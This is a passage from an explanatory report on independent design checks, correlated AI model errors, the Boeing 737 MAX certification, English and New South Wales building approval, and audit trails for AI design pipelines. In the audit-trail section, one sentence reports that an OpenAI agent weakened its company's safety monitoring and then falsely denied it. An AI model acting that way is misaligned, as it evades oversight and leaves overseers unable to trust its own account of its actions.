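With both rates at 0.2, the square root is 0.16. A correlation of 0.5 then gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 per cent.

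| Correlation | Errors both miss | Share of the designer's missed errors that the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check is still worth having, but three times as many errors get through as the firms would expect if they assumed independence.

A less independent checker can leave fewer errors undetected if it is more accurate. If the designer misses 20 per cent of errors, a checker who misses 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses and the designer's, leaves 5.6 per cent undetected. A checker who misses 30 per cent, with no correlation, leaves 6 per cent.

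### How often AI models make the same mistakes

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied this formula to AI. They gave the same true and false claims to 15 language models and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. In their main comparison, they judged whether a model treated a claim as true by using probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

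Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

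Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied much larger sets of multiple-choice answers. On one set, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. This figure leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not the correlation in the formula. They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, two of them may share fewer errors in total, but the second will find a smaller proportion of the errors the first still makes.

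Newer tests also found that AI models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all failed the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions, though the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. The models were often confident in their shared wrong answers.

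The most useful figure for engineering in the Colombian study may be that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A majority vote discards that correct answer if most models disagree with it. A design check does not need a vote, because one disagreement is enough reason for an engineer to look. But this produces many false alarms, and a reviewer who sees too many may start to ignore them.

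Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. An engineer could likewise ask each model whether a brace holds a bar in a given direction and, separately, whether the bar is free to move in that direction. But this would not reveal an error if both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

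None of these studies tested structural designs, and many of the models were weaker than the best available in late 2026, so the percentages should not be used to calculate a bridge's safety. The results still undermine the assumption that a model from another company provides an independent check.

### When the designer and the checker use the same model

Two firms with separate staff and perhaps separate budgets may still not produce independent calculations if they use the same AI model. They may not know that they share a model, since design products from different vendors can run on the same one. Each firm should therefore tell the other which models, versions, solvers and default settings it used. The AI Engineer's automated reviewer could not count as an independent check, because the team that built it also built the design system.

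Louis Berger used a different program from FIGG's and still missed the weak joint, so changing the software is not enough by itself. FIGG had figures from two programs that differed by a factor of about two, and used the lower one. The early hand check that protects in-house reviewers from automation bias is just as useful to an outside checker. The outside checker should go further and calculate all the critical joints, by hand or with a conventional solver, using inputs that the shared AI model did not supply. The two firms should then explain in writing every large difference between their results.

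Banning shared tools altogether would be a mistake. Louis Berger left out the joints and construction stages for lack of time and money, and software can now do much of that work cheaply. Checking every joint at every stage with FIGG's own program would probably have been more useful than checking only the members with a different one. The checker should list on the certificate which tools the two firms shared, what it calculated without them, and what nobody checked. It should refuse to sign if the unchecked items include a joint whose failure could bring down the structure.

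The owner or a public authority, not the designer, should appoint the checker and set the hours for the check. The appointment should last until the structure is complete, so that any repair or change of loading goes back to the checker. The checker also needs the power to stop work until the new calculation is ready.

Seeded errors, which can test a firm's own reviewers, could also measure how independent two checks are. Suppose the designer's reviewers and the outside checker separately review the same old designs, which contain 100 seeded errors. If each missed 20, about 4 shared misses would suggest that the checks were independent, while 12 would mean a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. In that case the firms should look for what the 12 errors have in common, such as a default value or a type of joint that the shared model handles badly, before paying for a third check that uses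 the same model.

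## Public approval when the applicant does part of the checking

A public authority usually has to approve a design, whether or not an outside firm has checked it. Builders need a permit before they start, and airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. Authorities rely mostly on the applicant's evidence and rarely repeat the designer's calculations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lets manufacturers' employees approve some of that evidence on its behalf. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after software that the pilots knew little about repeatedly pushed the nose down.

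### What an approval confirms

A permit or certificate records an authority's conclusion, based on the evidence it saw, that a design meets the rules, but it doesn't make a faulty design lawful. Under the International Building Code, a permit does not authorise any violation of the code, even one that appears on the approved drawings. In England, a completion certificate is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the work complies.

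Aviation authorities certify the design and each finished aircraft separately. According to the FAA, a type certificate confirms that the design meets all applicable design and safety requirements (2026), and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one particular aircraft is safe to operate (2025). Neither certificate shows that the requirements covered every danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, warns that complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety" when complex systems can interact in unforeseen ways.

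Authorities rely on applicants for practical reasons: a manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any official could, and a regulator would need thousands more specialists to repeat their work. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate some approvals. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that the US Congress has encouraged the FAA to delegate. City building departments make a similar choice when they accept an engineer's sealed calculations without redoing them.

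### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegates work to a unit inside the company through its Organization Designation Authorization programme. Members of the unit are company employees, but they decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The office also had to review the work that the FAA had not delegated.

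At the start of the 737 MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans, which set out how the company would show that the aircraft complied. The FAA handed over more as the project went on, including safety documents for the software later involved in the crashes.

The unit's members were supposed to act independently of Boeing's commercial interests. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also discouraged members from contacting the FAA. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, they had to try to resolve difficulties within the unit first, and to give the unit a summary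 of any technical conversation with FAA engineers.

The age of the design made changes harder to follow. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the agency's Changed Product Rule let Boeing reassess only the parts that it had changed or that the changes affected. Boeing therefore revised many documents from the previous model, and the description of the new software was scattered across several of them.

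### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which affected its handling when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

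Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and analysed the effects of failures in that version. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser much further at low speed, raising the maximum movement in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not update the safety assessment, and the international reviewers found no documented safety analysis of any later version of the software.

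Boeing did not revise the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds seemed to create no greater danger. It also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the aircraft's trim after each. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia, and it activated four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

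The failure calculation made another questionable assumption. A failure with "hazardous" effects could have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Boeing's assessment assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, and multiplied this by the probability that the system would fail:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that this was not the standard industry method. The allowance is not reasonable if the failure is also dangerous outside that part of the flight range. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS soon after take-off, during what should have been an ordinary climb.

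Boeing counted on the pilots as the main protection against a malfunction. Federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic".

### Who was not told

Some FAA staff may have received briefings on MCAS, but the certification documents did not make its key features clear. Several groups had to make decisions without information that others had.

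| Who lacked information | What they did not know | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| FAA engineers | Important details of MCAS's inputs, limits and low-speed role | Boeing's designers |
| FAA officials responsible for the pilots' manual | The redesign of March 2016 | Boeing's managers |
| The FAA as a whole | The ten-second simulator result | Boeing, including four employees who acted for the FAA |
| Airline pilots | That MCAS existed | Boeing and some FAA staff |

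Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The evidence is clearer that Boeing wanted to draw less attention to MCAS. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising it as a new function could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Those present planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an employee acting for the FAA agreed. In 2015 another such employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor data, but didn't pass them to the FAA.

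These employees had much of the information and competence needed to judge MCAS, but they worked for the company whose schedule depended on the answer. The FAA had the authority to refuse a certificate but lacked the information. Together the two groups met the three conditions for sound responsibility, but neither clearly met all three alone.

### Was delegation to blame?

The official reviews disagree about how serious a problem delegation was. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blames regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it regulates. It describes cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. The international reviewers thought extensive delegation doesn't have to compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved, but that more FAA involvement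 with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

The international reviewers' position is more convincing as a general rule. Keeping review of the MCAS documents at the FAA would not have been enough, because its engineers would have received the same outdated assessment. They would have needed to know about the redesign or ask what had changed since then. But the House report is right that independence matters, since a Boeing employee had already asked about the single sensor and the company still delivered the aircraft without fixing the problem.

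The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process therefore allowed the FAA to approve a design without fully understanding one of its most dangerous features.

### Reform since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, the law strengthened oversight of delegation, required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, and ordered an independent review of Boeing's unit. It also protected manufacturing employees who report safety problems and set up confidential reporting for FAA engineers, as the Eno Center for Transportation's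 *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* explains.

Applicants must now tell the FAA about all the new systems and intended changes to existing systems that they know of, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. They must also report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. This is probably the most useful reform for a case like MCAS, because it would have covered the 2016 redesign.

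Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still open in June 2026. One was to update the Changed Product Rule so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. The other concerned how the FAA documents its evaluations of pilot training and flight tests.

Having the regulator do more of the testing itself doesn't guarantee independence either. While the FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again, it ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

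The FAA has since approved the two remaining versions of the 737 MAX. Before certifying the MAX 7 in August 2026, it carried out or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and other safety-critical areas. It also required changes to the flight-control software and pilot alerts. It certified the MAX 10 in October after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

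The FAA has also returned some work to Boeing. It stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that production quality findings over eight months were comparable whichever organisation issued the certificates. In July 2026, it let Boeing issue all of them again.

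This was a sensible way to test delegation, because it compared the company's decisions with the regulator's on similar aircraft. But it tested only whether Boeing could check that finished aircraft matched an approved design. It could not show how well Boeing's employees would judge a new design, which was the problem with MCAS.

*Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill meant to speed up certification of electric air taxis and similar aircraft by simplifying the process. These designs have little operating history, so the FAA will again depend heavily on what the manufacturers tell it.

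### England's approval gateways

England has moved in the opposite direction for tall residential buildings. Developers could once choose a private inspector to approve their work. Since October 2023, only the Building Safety Regulator can approve new residential buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. It does so at two stages, called gateway two and gateway three. (Gateway one is a fire safety check during the planning application.)

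At gateway two, before construction starts, the applicant must submit detailed drawings and explain how the design meets each relevant building regulation. The application also covers fire safety, the competence of the people involved, and how the project will control construction and record changes. The regulator must approve any later major changes before anyone builds them. Under a similar rule, Boeing would have needed a new decision from the regulator on the MCAS redesign.

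At gateway three, before anyone moves in, the applicant must supply drawings of the completed building. The principal designer and principal contractor must sign statements that they have met their duties, and the applicant must hand the safety information to whoever will manage the building. The regulator can inspect the work. It still relies on the applicant's evidence, but the applicant's staff do not decide whether that evidence is good enough.

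This independence has come with long delays. The regulator is supposed to decide on a new building at gateway two within 12 weeks, but decisions in 2025 often took more than twice as long. The regulator said that roughly 70 per cent of applications failed to meet the requirements. Developers complained that review teams wanted different things, and that it was hard to discuss a problem with the regulator before receiving a rejection. During 2025 the regulator set up a central team to review new buildings, instead of assembling reviewers from local councils and fire services for each application.

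The rejection rate is weak evidence of how many dangerous designs the gateways have stopped, because an application can fail over a missing document even if the building would have been safe. One reason applications fail is that design-and-build contractors are used to finishing the design during construction, whereas gateway two requires most of it in advance. This requirement is inconvenient for contractors, but it is the purpose of the gateway. At Grenfell, building control issued a completion certificate without having asked for full details of the cladding.

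### Where authorities use AI to check plans

Slow approvals make AI attractive to authorities. In April 2025, after wildfires had destroyed thousands of homes, California's governor announced that the city and county of Los Angeles would use plan-checking software from the Australian company Archistar. The software reads drawings with computer vision and compares them with zoning and building rules. Applicants can use it to find and correct problems before submitting their plans. Public staff still review the plans and decide whether to issue permits. Honolulu and Seattle have tried CivCheck, another product that helps applicants and reviewers find problems in permit applications.

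Such tools are best suited to rules with a clear measurement, such as the height of a house or its distance from the boundary. Deciding whether a load path makes sense is much harder, especially if the structural calculations are in a separate document. At the Los Angeles launch, the developer Rick Caruso, whose organisation supported the project, predicted that a process lasting weeks or months could take hours or days. There seems to be no published measurement of how much time the software has saved there or how many defects it misses. A city could count the missed defects by running the software on old applications whose defects are known.

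If the software misses a defect, the engineer of record remains responsible for the sealed design. The authority may owe the owner nothing, because California law generally protects public bodies from claims over discretionary permit decisions and careless inspections of other people's property. The vendor's liability depends largely on its contract. An authority could therefore adopt a poor tool and pay little for the defects the tool misses.

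### When AI designs, AI checks and an official signs

Suppose an AI pipeline designs a block of flats and runs the city's checking software on the design. It corrects each violation and repeats the check until no warnings remain. The applicant's engineer seals the drawings and a city plan examiner receives them with the clean report. The examiner has an hour to decide whether to approve them.

The clean report is weaker evidence of a sound design than it appears. Suppose the pipeline's early designs contain 100 errors and the software can detect 80 of them. If the pipeline corrects those 80 without creating others, the design is much better, but it still has 20 errors that the software can't detect. The city will therefore find nothing by running the same software again. In the terms used earlier for independent checks, the city's check has a correlation of 1 with the applicant's.

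The examiner also loses a useful clue. When people submit drawings with many small violations, an examiner can guess that the rest of the work needs a closer look, but an AI pipeline removes the visible violations whether or not the structure is sound.

The three-condition test gives a mixed result for this examiner:

- **Information:** The examiner knows which checks the design passed, but perhaps not which rules the software left out or what dimensions and loads it read from the drawings.
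- **Competence and time:** An examiner who knows the building code well may not be a structural engineer, and an hour is too short to trace the loads through a block of flats.
- **Authority:** The examiner can legally refuse the permit. In practice, it is hard to hold up a project with a clean report when the city bought the software to speed up approvals, and managers can overrule the examiner, as the FAA's did.

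It would be unfair to hold this examiner responsible for a hidden structural error. The city's managers are better placed to answer for it, because they chose the software and set the review time. The examiner would still be at fault for ignoring an obvious problem or not asking for a missing calculation.

The city could give examiners a list of the rules the software does not check and have them spend most of their time on those. It could also adapt the FAA's alternating weeks by having examiners fully check a random sample of applications before seeing the software's report, then compare their findings with it. Suppose the city approves 500 buildings a year and fully checks 50. If 5 per cent of designs contain a serious defect that a full check would catch, the sample has about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent do, the chance falls to about 39 per cent,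 so the city would need a larger sample to find rarer defects.

The permit should state which requirements the software checked, which the examiner checked personally, and which rest only on the engineer's seal. An owner who saw that nobody at the city had examined the structure might then pay for an independent check.

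## Records and audits that show who decided what

A permit can list who checked each requirement only if people recorded their checks at the time. After a failure, memories often conflict. The Hyatt Regency engineers and the steel fabricator never agreed on whether a telephone call about the rods took place. At Grenfell Tower, an architect and a fire engineer gave opposite accounts of what one had told the other about the insulation. An audit trail can settle such disputes. It is a record, made at the time, that lets an outsider reconstruct who or what made each design decision.

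### What the traditional records prove

Engineering firms have long kept four main types of record.

| Record | What it contains | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation package | Loads, assumptions, code edition, calculations, and the initials of whoever prepared and checked them | Somebody calculated this part using these figures | Whether the final drawings match |
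| Revision log | The date of each version of a drawing and a note of what changed | Which version was current on a given day | Whether anyone recalculated after the change |
| Request for information | A numbered question from the builder or fabricator, with the designer's written answer | Who raised a problem and who answered | Whether the answer came from a calculation or from memory |
| Check certificate | A signed statement that a named checker reviewed certain documents | Who accepted responsibility for the check | How thorough it was |

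At the Hyatt, the engineer reportedly asked for a written request for the change to two rods but never received one. A numbered request for information would have stayed open on a list until somebody answered it. A missing record can also count against an engineer. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, testified that he had checked one aspect of the beam's strength, but his firm's files had no record of the check, and the court inferred that he had not done the calculations the change required.

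Certificates are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Louis Berger's certificate for the Miami footbridge did not list what the firm had checked. If it had, any reader could have seen that the firm had not checked the joints.

Bottle, writing for the Institution of Civil Engineers, lists inadequate record keeping and unclear responsibilities among the reasons buildings fail. Poor records cause damage indirectly, when the next person in the process relies on a check that nobody did.

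### England's golden thread

English law now requires a digital record, called the golden thread, for tall residential blocks and other higher-risk buildings. *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023) require the client to arrange an electronic store and put the design into it before construction begins. The store also holds the approved plans, the evidence that they comply, records of major changes and earlier versions of updated documents. The information must be accurate, secure and understandable to the people who will use it. The system must record who made each change and the date.

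When the work is finished, the client hands information to whoever will be responsible for the building. The recipient must confirm in writing that they can open it and that it is enough for them to understand, operate and maintain the building. This handover covers the application for a completion certificate and its accompanying documents, so the client may keep the superseded versions that show how the design developed. The duty continues while people live in the building. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, someone who gives up responsibility for a higher-risk residential building without passing on the golden thread can face up to two years in prison.

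At Grenfell, such a store would have held all three versions of Exova's fire strategy, but someone would still have had to compare them to see that the promised analysis had never arrived.

The regulations are written as if a person makes each change. If an AI pipeline updates 200 drawings overnight, the store should include the name of the engineer who started the run or accepted the result, because no one can question a software account about the changes. The golden thread also doesn't have to include the prompts, the model version or the options the pipeline rejected.

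### What an AI design pipeline should record

When a language model produces a design, the record has to capture its choices as they happen. A colleague can ask a human designer later why they chose a particular beam, but any explanation a model gives afterwards may not be the real reason. The model may also make hundreds of choices from one version of a drawing to the next.

| Item | What to keep | What an outsider can learn from it |
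|---|---|---|
| Brief | The client's wording and the pipeline's structured version of it | Whether the pipeline misread or dropped a requirement |
| Model and version | The name and version of every AI model, solver and set of rules | Whether a software update changed the design |
| Prompts | All instructions, including standing ones written by the vendor or the firm | What people asked the model to do |
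| Input data | Loads, ground conditions and product data, with default values marked | Which figures nobody chose for this project |
| Solver files | The input and output of each run that supports the design, including errors and relaxed tolerances | Whether the calculation gives the same result again |
| Rejected options | The main alternatives, their scores and why they lost | Whether the client would have preferred another design |
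| Human edits | The values before and after, with a name and date | Which decisions people made themselves |
| Reasons for acceptance | A few sentences by the responsible engineer, with their own check figures | What the engineer relied on |
| File fingerprints | A hash of every file above and of the sealed drawings | Whether a file is the one the engineer approved |

A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. The widely used formula SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code. Suppose an engineer approves a fabrication model with a continuous nine-metre rod, and a program later divides the rod in two. The new file's hash won't match the one in the approval, so the fabricator can tell that the approval belongs to a different model.

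Hashes have two practical weaknesses. Resaving a file can change its hash even if the design is the same, because many programs store the date in the file. Also, anyone who controls the archive could replace both a file and its hash. To guard against this, the firm should give the client or the independent checker a copy of the hash list on the day the engineer seals the drawings.

Yu and colleagues kept such a trail for the AI Engineer, the system that designed the floating wind platform. It consists of event logs, solver input files and a list of SHA-256 hashes. The logs record each tool the system ran, each parameter it changed, whether each solver run succeeded, and fingerprints of the geometry along the way. When the certifier's panel questioned a result, the team could trace that result to the computation behind it. If the panel doubted the fatigue life of a weld, for example, the team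 could follow the reported number back to the solver run that produced it, then to the wall thickness and wave loads in the input file.

Yu and colleagues say the trail substantially shortened their response time, but they give no times and had no comparison. The people searching the logs had also built the system, so they knew where to look. A harder test would be whether engineers from another firm could answer the panel's questions using the same archive. The main description of the trail also doesn't mention the prompts, the language model's version or anyone's reasons for accepting a result, which would matter in a dispute about a person's judgement rather than a calculation.

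The log should come from the software that runs the tools, not from the AI agent's own summary, because an agent's account of its own actions can be false. ABC News reported in October 2026 that one of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

### What North Carolina and the surveyors' institution require

Two professional bodies already require records of AI use, but they emphasize different things. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors focuses on technical evidence. It tells engineers to keep their calculations and drawings, all AI input and output data, the processing methods, their assessments of the AI tools, and the procedures they used to validate the results. These records must support the engineer's claim of responsible charge. An engineer who must be able to reproduce the output without AI will need most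 of them anyway.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members inspect, value and cost buildings, concentrates on judgement. Its mandatory standard took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, set out the records that a firm needs whenever AI has a material effect on its service:

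- a written assessment of whether AI is the right tool for the task
- a register of AI systems, with the purpose of each, the date of first use and the date of the next review
- a register of risks, such as bias and wrong output, which the firm reviews at least every quarter
- a written decision on whether each output is reliable enough to use

The most useful record is a surveyor's written decision on whether an AI output is reliable enough to use. It must state the assumptions, each concern about reliability and the reason for it, whether anything could reduce the concern, and a conclusion. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for using the output. North Carolina has no equivalent requirement, so an engineer there could keep every input and output without recording why they trusted the result.

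The RICS standard requires less technical detail. The register doesn't have to include the model's version, so it might not show an update that changed the results. Firms must ask suppliers in writing about training data, legal compliance, liability and environmental impact, and record any missing answers as risks. For a structural design tool, they should also ask for the default values, the editions of the design codes it uses and the cases in which it has failed. An engineering firm would benefit from keeping both North Carolina's files and the RICS standard's written decision.

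For automated or high-volume work, RICS accepts random samples, which it calls dip samples, instead of a written decision on every output. Sampling finds common errors, such as a wrong default that affects many connections, much more reliably than rare ones. If one connection in 400 is faulty, an engineer who checks 20 at random has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it. A firm can use samples to monitor its pipeline, but somebody still has to check every connection whose failure could bring down the structure.

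### What a complete log can't show

Running the pipeline again may produce a different design. Yu and colleagues say their solvers give the same results from the same inputs, but that chance affects the language model's higher-level decisions about what to try next. Elsewhere, they describe the system's replanning as deterministic. Both statements can be true only if fixed rules determine the response to a known fault and the model has some freedom in the rest of the search.

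If a pipeline makes 200 choices and has a 99 per cent chance of repeating each one, the chance of an identical rerun is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Yu and colleagues recommend fixing the software versions and running the search several times from different random starting points. The firm should also keep the original outputs, since the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone investigates. An investigator can then rerun the solver on the saved files to test whether the structure is strong enough, even if nobody can repeat the search that found it.

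A log shows who approved a design, but not whether they understood it. It can prove that a review was inadequate, for example if an engineer approved 1,600 sheets in 40 minutes, an average of 1.5 seconds each. But 40 hours would not prove that the engineer had followed the load path, since the drawings might just have been open on the screen. Written reasons are better evidence if they include something the engineer worked out independently, such as the expected force in a critical member. Otherwise the engineer could ask an AI to write the reasons too.

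Long logs often go unread. If a sizing search runs for 100 rounds and tests 300 load cases in each, it produces 30,000 results before anyone looks at the drawings. The reviewer needs a short list of exceptions, including default values, relaxed tolerances, failed runs, skipped checks and changes since the last approval. Conventional software should extract this list by fixed rules, because a language model summarising the log could leave out an important entry. Decisions that engineers make by telephone will also be missing from the log unless one of them writes them down.

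### Audits after the engineer has signed

Regulators can use these records to examine a design after an engineer has signed it. New South Wales, Australia, built such a system after serious defects in apartment buildings, including Sydney's Opal and Mascot Towers, damaged public confidence. Its parliament passed the Design and Building Practitioners Act in June 2020, and most of it took effect in July 2021, according to the Public Accountability and Works Committee's *Review into the Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020* (2025).

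The Act covers apartment buildings, boarding houses, hostels and residential care buildings. A registered designer must declare that each regulated design complies with the Building Code of Australia. The builder must lodge the designs and declarations on a government website before starting work, build from them, and later declare that the finished building complies. If the builder wants to change an important building element, a registered designer must prepare and declare a new design before that work begins. At Grenfell, a rule like this would have required somebody to declare a design with the substitute insulation before Harley installed it.

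NSW Government's *How we audit design and building practitioners* explains how the regulator, Building Commission NSW, checks these declarations. The commission selects people to audit based on risk, which it judges from complaints, past discipline and project complexity. Auditors check whether the drawings are detailed enough to build from, whether the designer took account of other people's designs, and whether the evidence supports the declaration. They can send technical questions to outside experts. Outcomes range from no action or training to a fine, a stop-work order or prosecution. A firm that fails to provide a required design declaration faces a penalty of up to A$165,000.

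Software does part of the checking. According to NSW Government's *Design practitioner obligations when working on regulated buildings*, every declared drawing must carry a standard title block, from which the website extracts data. A program then confirms that the registration number belongs to a registered person. This check would catch an invented number, but not a real one that a pipeline had added without the engineer's knowledge.

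By April 2023 the regulator had begun 75 design audits covering 70 developments and issued five final stop-work orders. Some designers had declared fire systems based on rough diagrams without dimensions. The declarations identified these designers but did not ensure that they finished their designs before declaring them.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of declared designs that comply. The available compliance figures cover a later stage, when the regulator orders a builder to repair defects, and they conflict. The Urban Developer's *Two NSW Developers Face Court Over Building Defects* reports that builders had complied with almost 70 per cent of recent orders, most of which concerned houses and other small projects. City Hub's *NSW Building Regulator Falls Behind on Enforcement* reports that at least 60 per cent of 208 orders had not been fully complied with. The two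 reports may cover different orders and count partial repairs differently. Neither figure measures the quality of the original designs.

Firms can audit themselves without waiting for a regulator. In a quality audit, someone from outside the project checks whether the team on a finished job followed the firm's procedures. GCE, the Hyatt engineers' firm, required a detailed check of unusual connections. An auditor reviewing the hotel's file in 1979 could have found no record of this check for the walkway hangers.

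A bad design can pass an audit of procedures if its paperwork is complete. For AI-produced work, the auditor should also pick one critical joint on the sealed drawings, trace it back to the brief using only the audit trail, and recalculate it. If the auditor can't do this in a couple of hours, an investigator or licensing board will struggle too.

### Confidential reports through CROSS

Audits find problems in the projects someone chooses to examine. CROSS, the British confidential reporting scheme, relies on people who notice problems in their own or others' work. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) and the Institution of Civil Engineers founded it in 2005. It is the UK's official voluntary reporting system for building safety until 2028, according to IStructE's *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System for building safety*.

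A professional reports a safety concern or near miss to CROSS, which edits the report to remove identifying details. A panel of experts comments on what went wrong and how people could have avoided it. Livesey explains that the published version begins with a one- or two-sentence overview, followed by lessons for each profession, the edited report and the panel's comments. Anyone can read it on the CROSS website.

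England also requires the principal designer and principal contractor of a higher-risk building to tell the regulator without undue delay about any structural or fire safety problem that could kill or seriously injure a significant number of people, and to send a written report within 10 days. They must report a flaw even if it exists only in the design, if it would create such a risk once built. To encourage honest reports, the law generally prevents prosecutors from using the information against the person who supplied it, with exceptions for offences such as giving false information.

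No published CROSS report appears to concern a design produced by AI. The nearest ones involve conventional software, such as the steel section with wrong properties and a report on the risks of outdated design programs. Structural engineers are discussing AI, and Jones (2025) summarises a June 2025 meeting about its safety risks and benefits in *Roundtable*. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that AI designs are safe, because most firms don't yet use AI for technical design, and an engineer who finds a missing load may not know that software left it out.

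AI also makes this kind of reporting more valuable. One engineer's mistake offers others a general lesson, but a wrong default value in a vendor's software may have put the same error in the current drawings of every firm using that version. An anonymised report that left out the product's name would not alert those firms to check their drawings. CROSS could publish the software's name and version, or at least pass them to the vendor and the regulator, while still protecting the reporter and the project.

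### Which practices have reduced defects

New South Wales has the best data on results. For its *2025 Strata Defects Survey* (2026), Building Commission NSW asked strata managers, who look after the shared parts of apartment buildings, about serious defects in 520 of 1,238 buildings. Newer buildings had far fewer serious defects of most types.

| Serious defect | Buildings registered 2018–2021 | Buildings registered 2022–2024 |
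|---|---|---|
| Waterproofing | 52% | 22% |
| Fire safety | 32% | 16% |
| Roof and wall enclosures | 26% | 15% |
| Structure | 21% | 10% |
| Key services | 15% | 14% |
| Non-compliant cladding | 2% | 0% |

These differences are encouraging, but the buildings' ages could explain much of them. According to Building Commission NSW's *Why we conduct the research*, the survey ran from June to August 2025, when the newer buildings were roughly one to three and a half years old and the older ones up to seven. A leak may take years to appear, and ARBV's *Building defects, professional standards and compliance culture*, from the architects' regulator in neighbouring Victoria, says the same of defects in general. A fairer comparison would survey the newer buildings again in about 2029, when they will be as old as the older ones were in 2025.

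Even then, nobody could credit the declarations alone. Many buildings registered in early 2022 must have been designed before declarations became compulsory in July 2021. The regulator also gained powers in September 2020 to inspect apartment buildings, order repairs and block occupation. Those powers could have improved construction without changing the designs.

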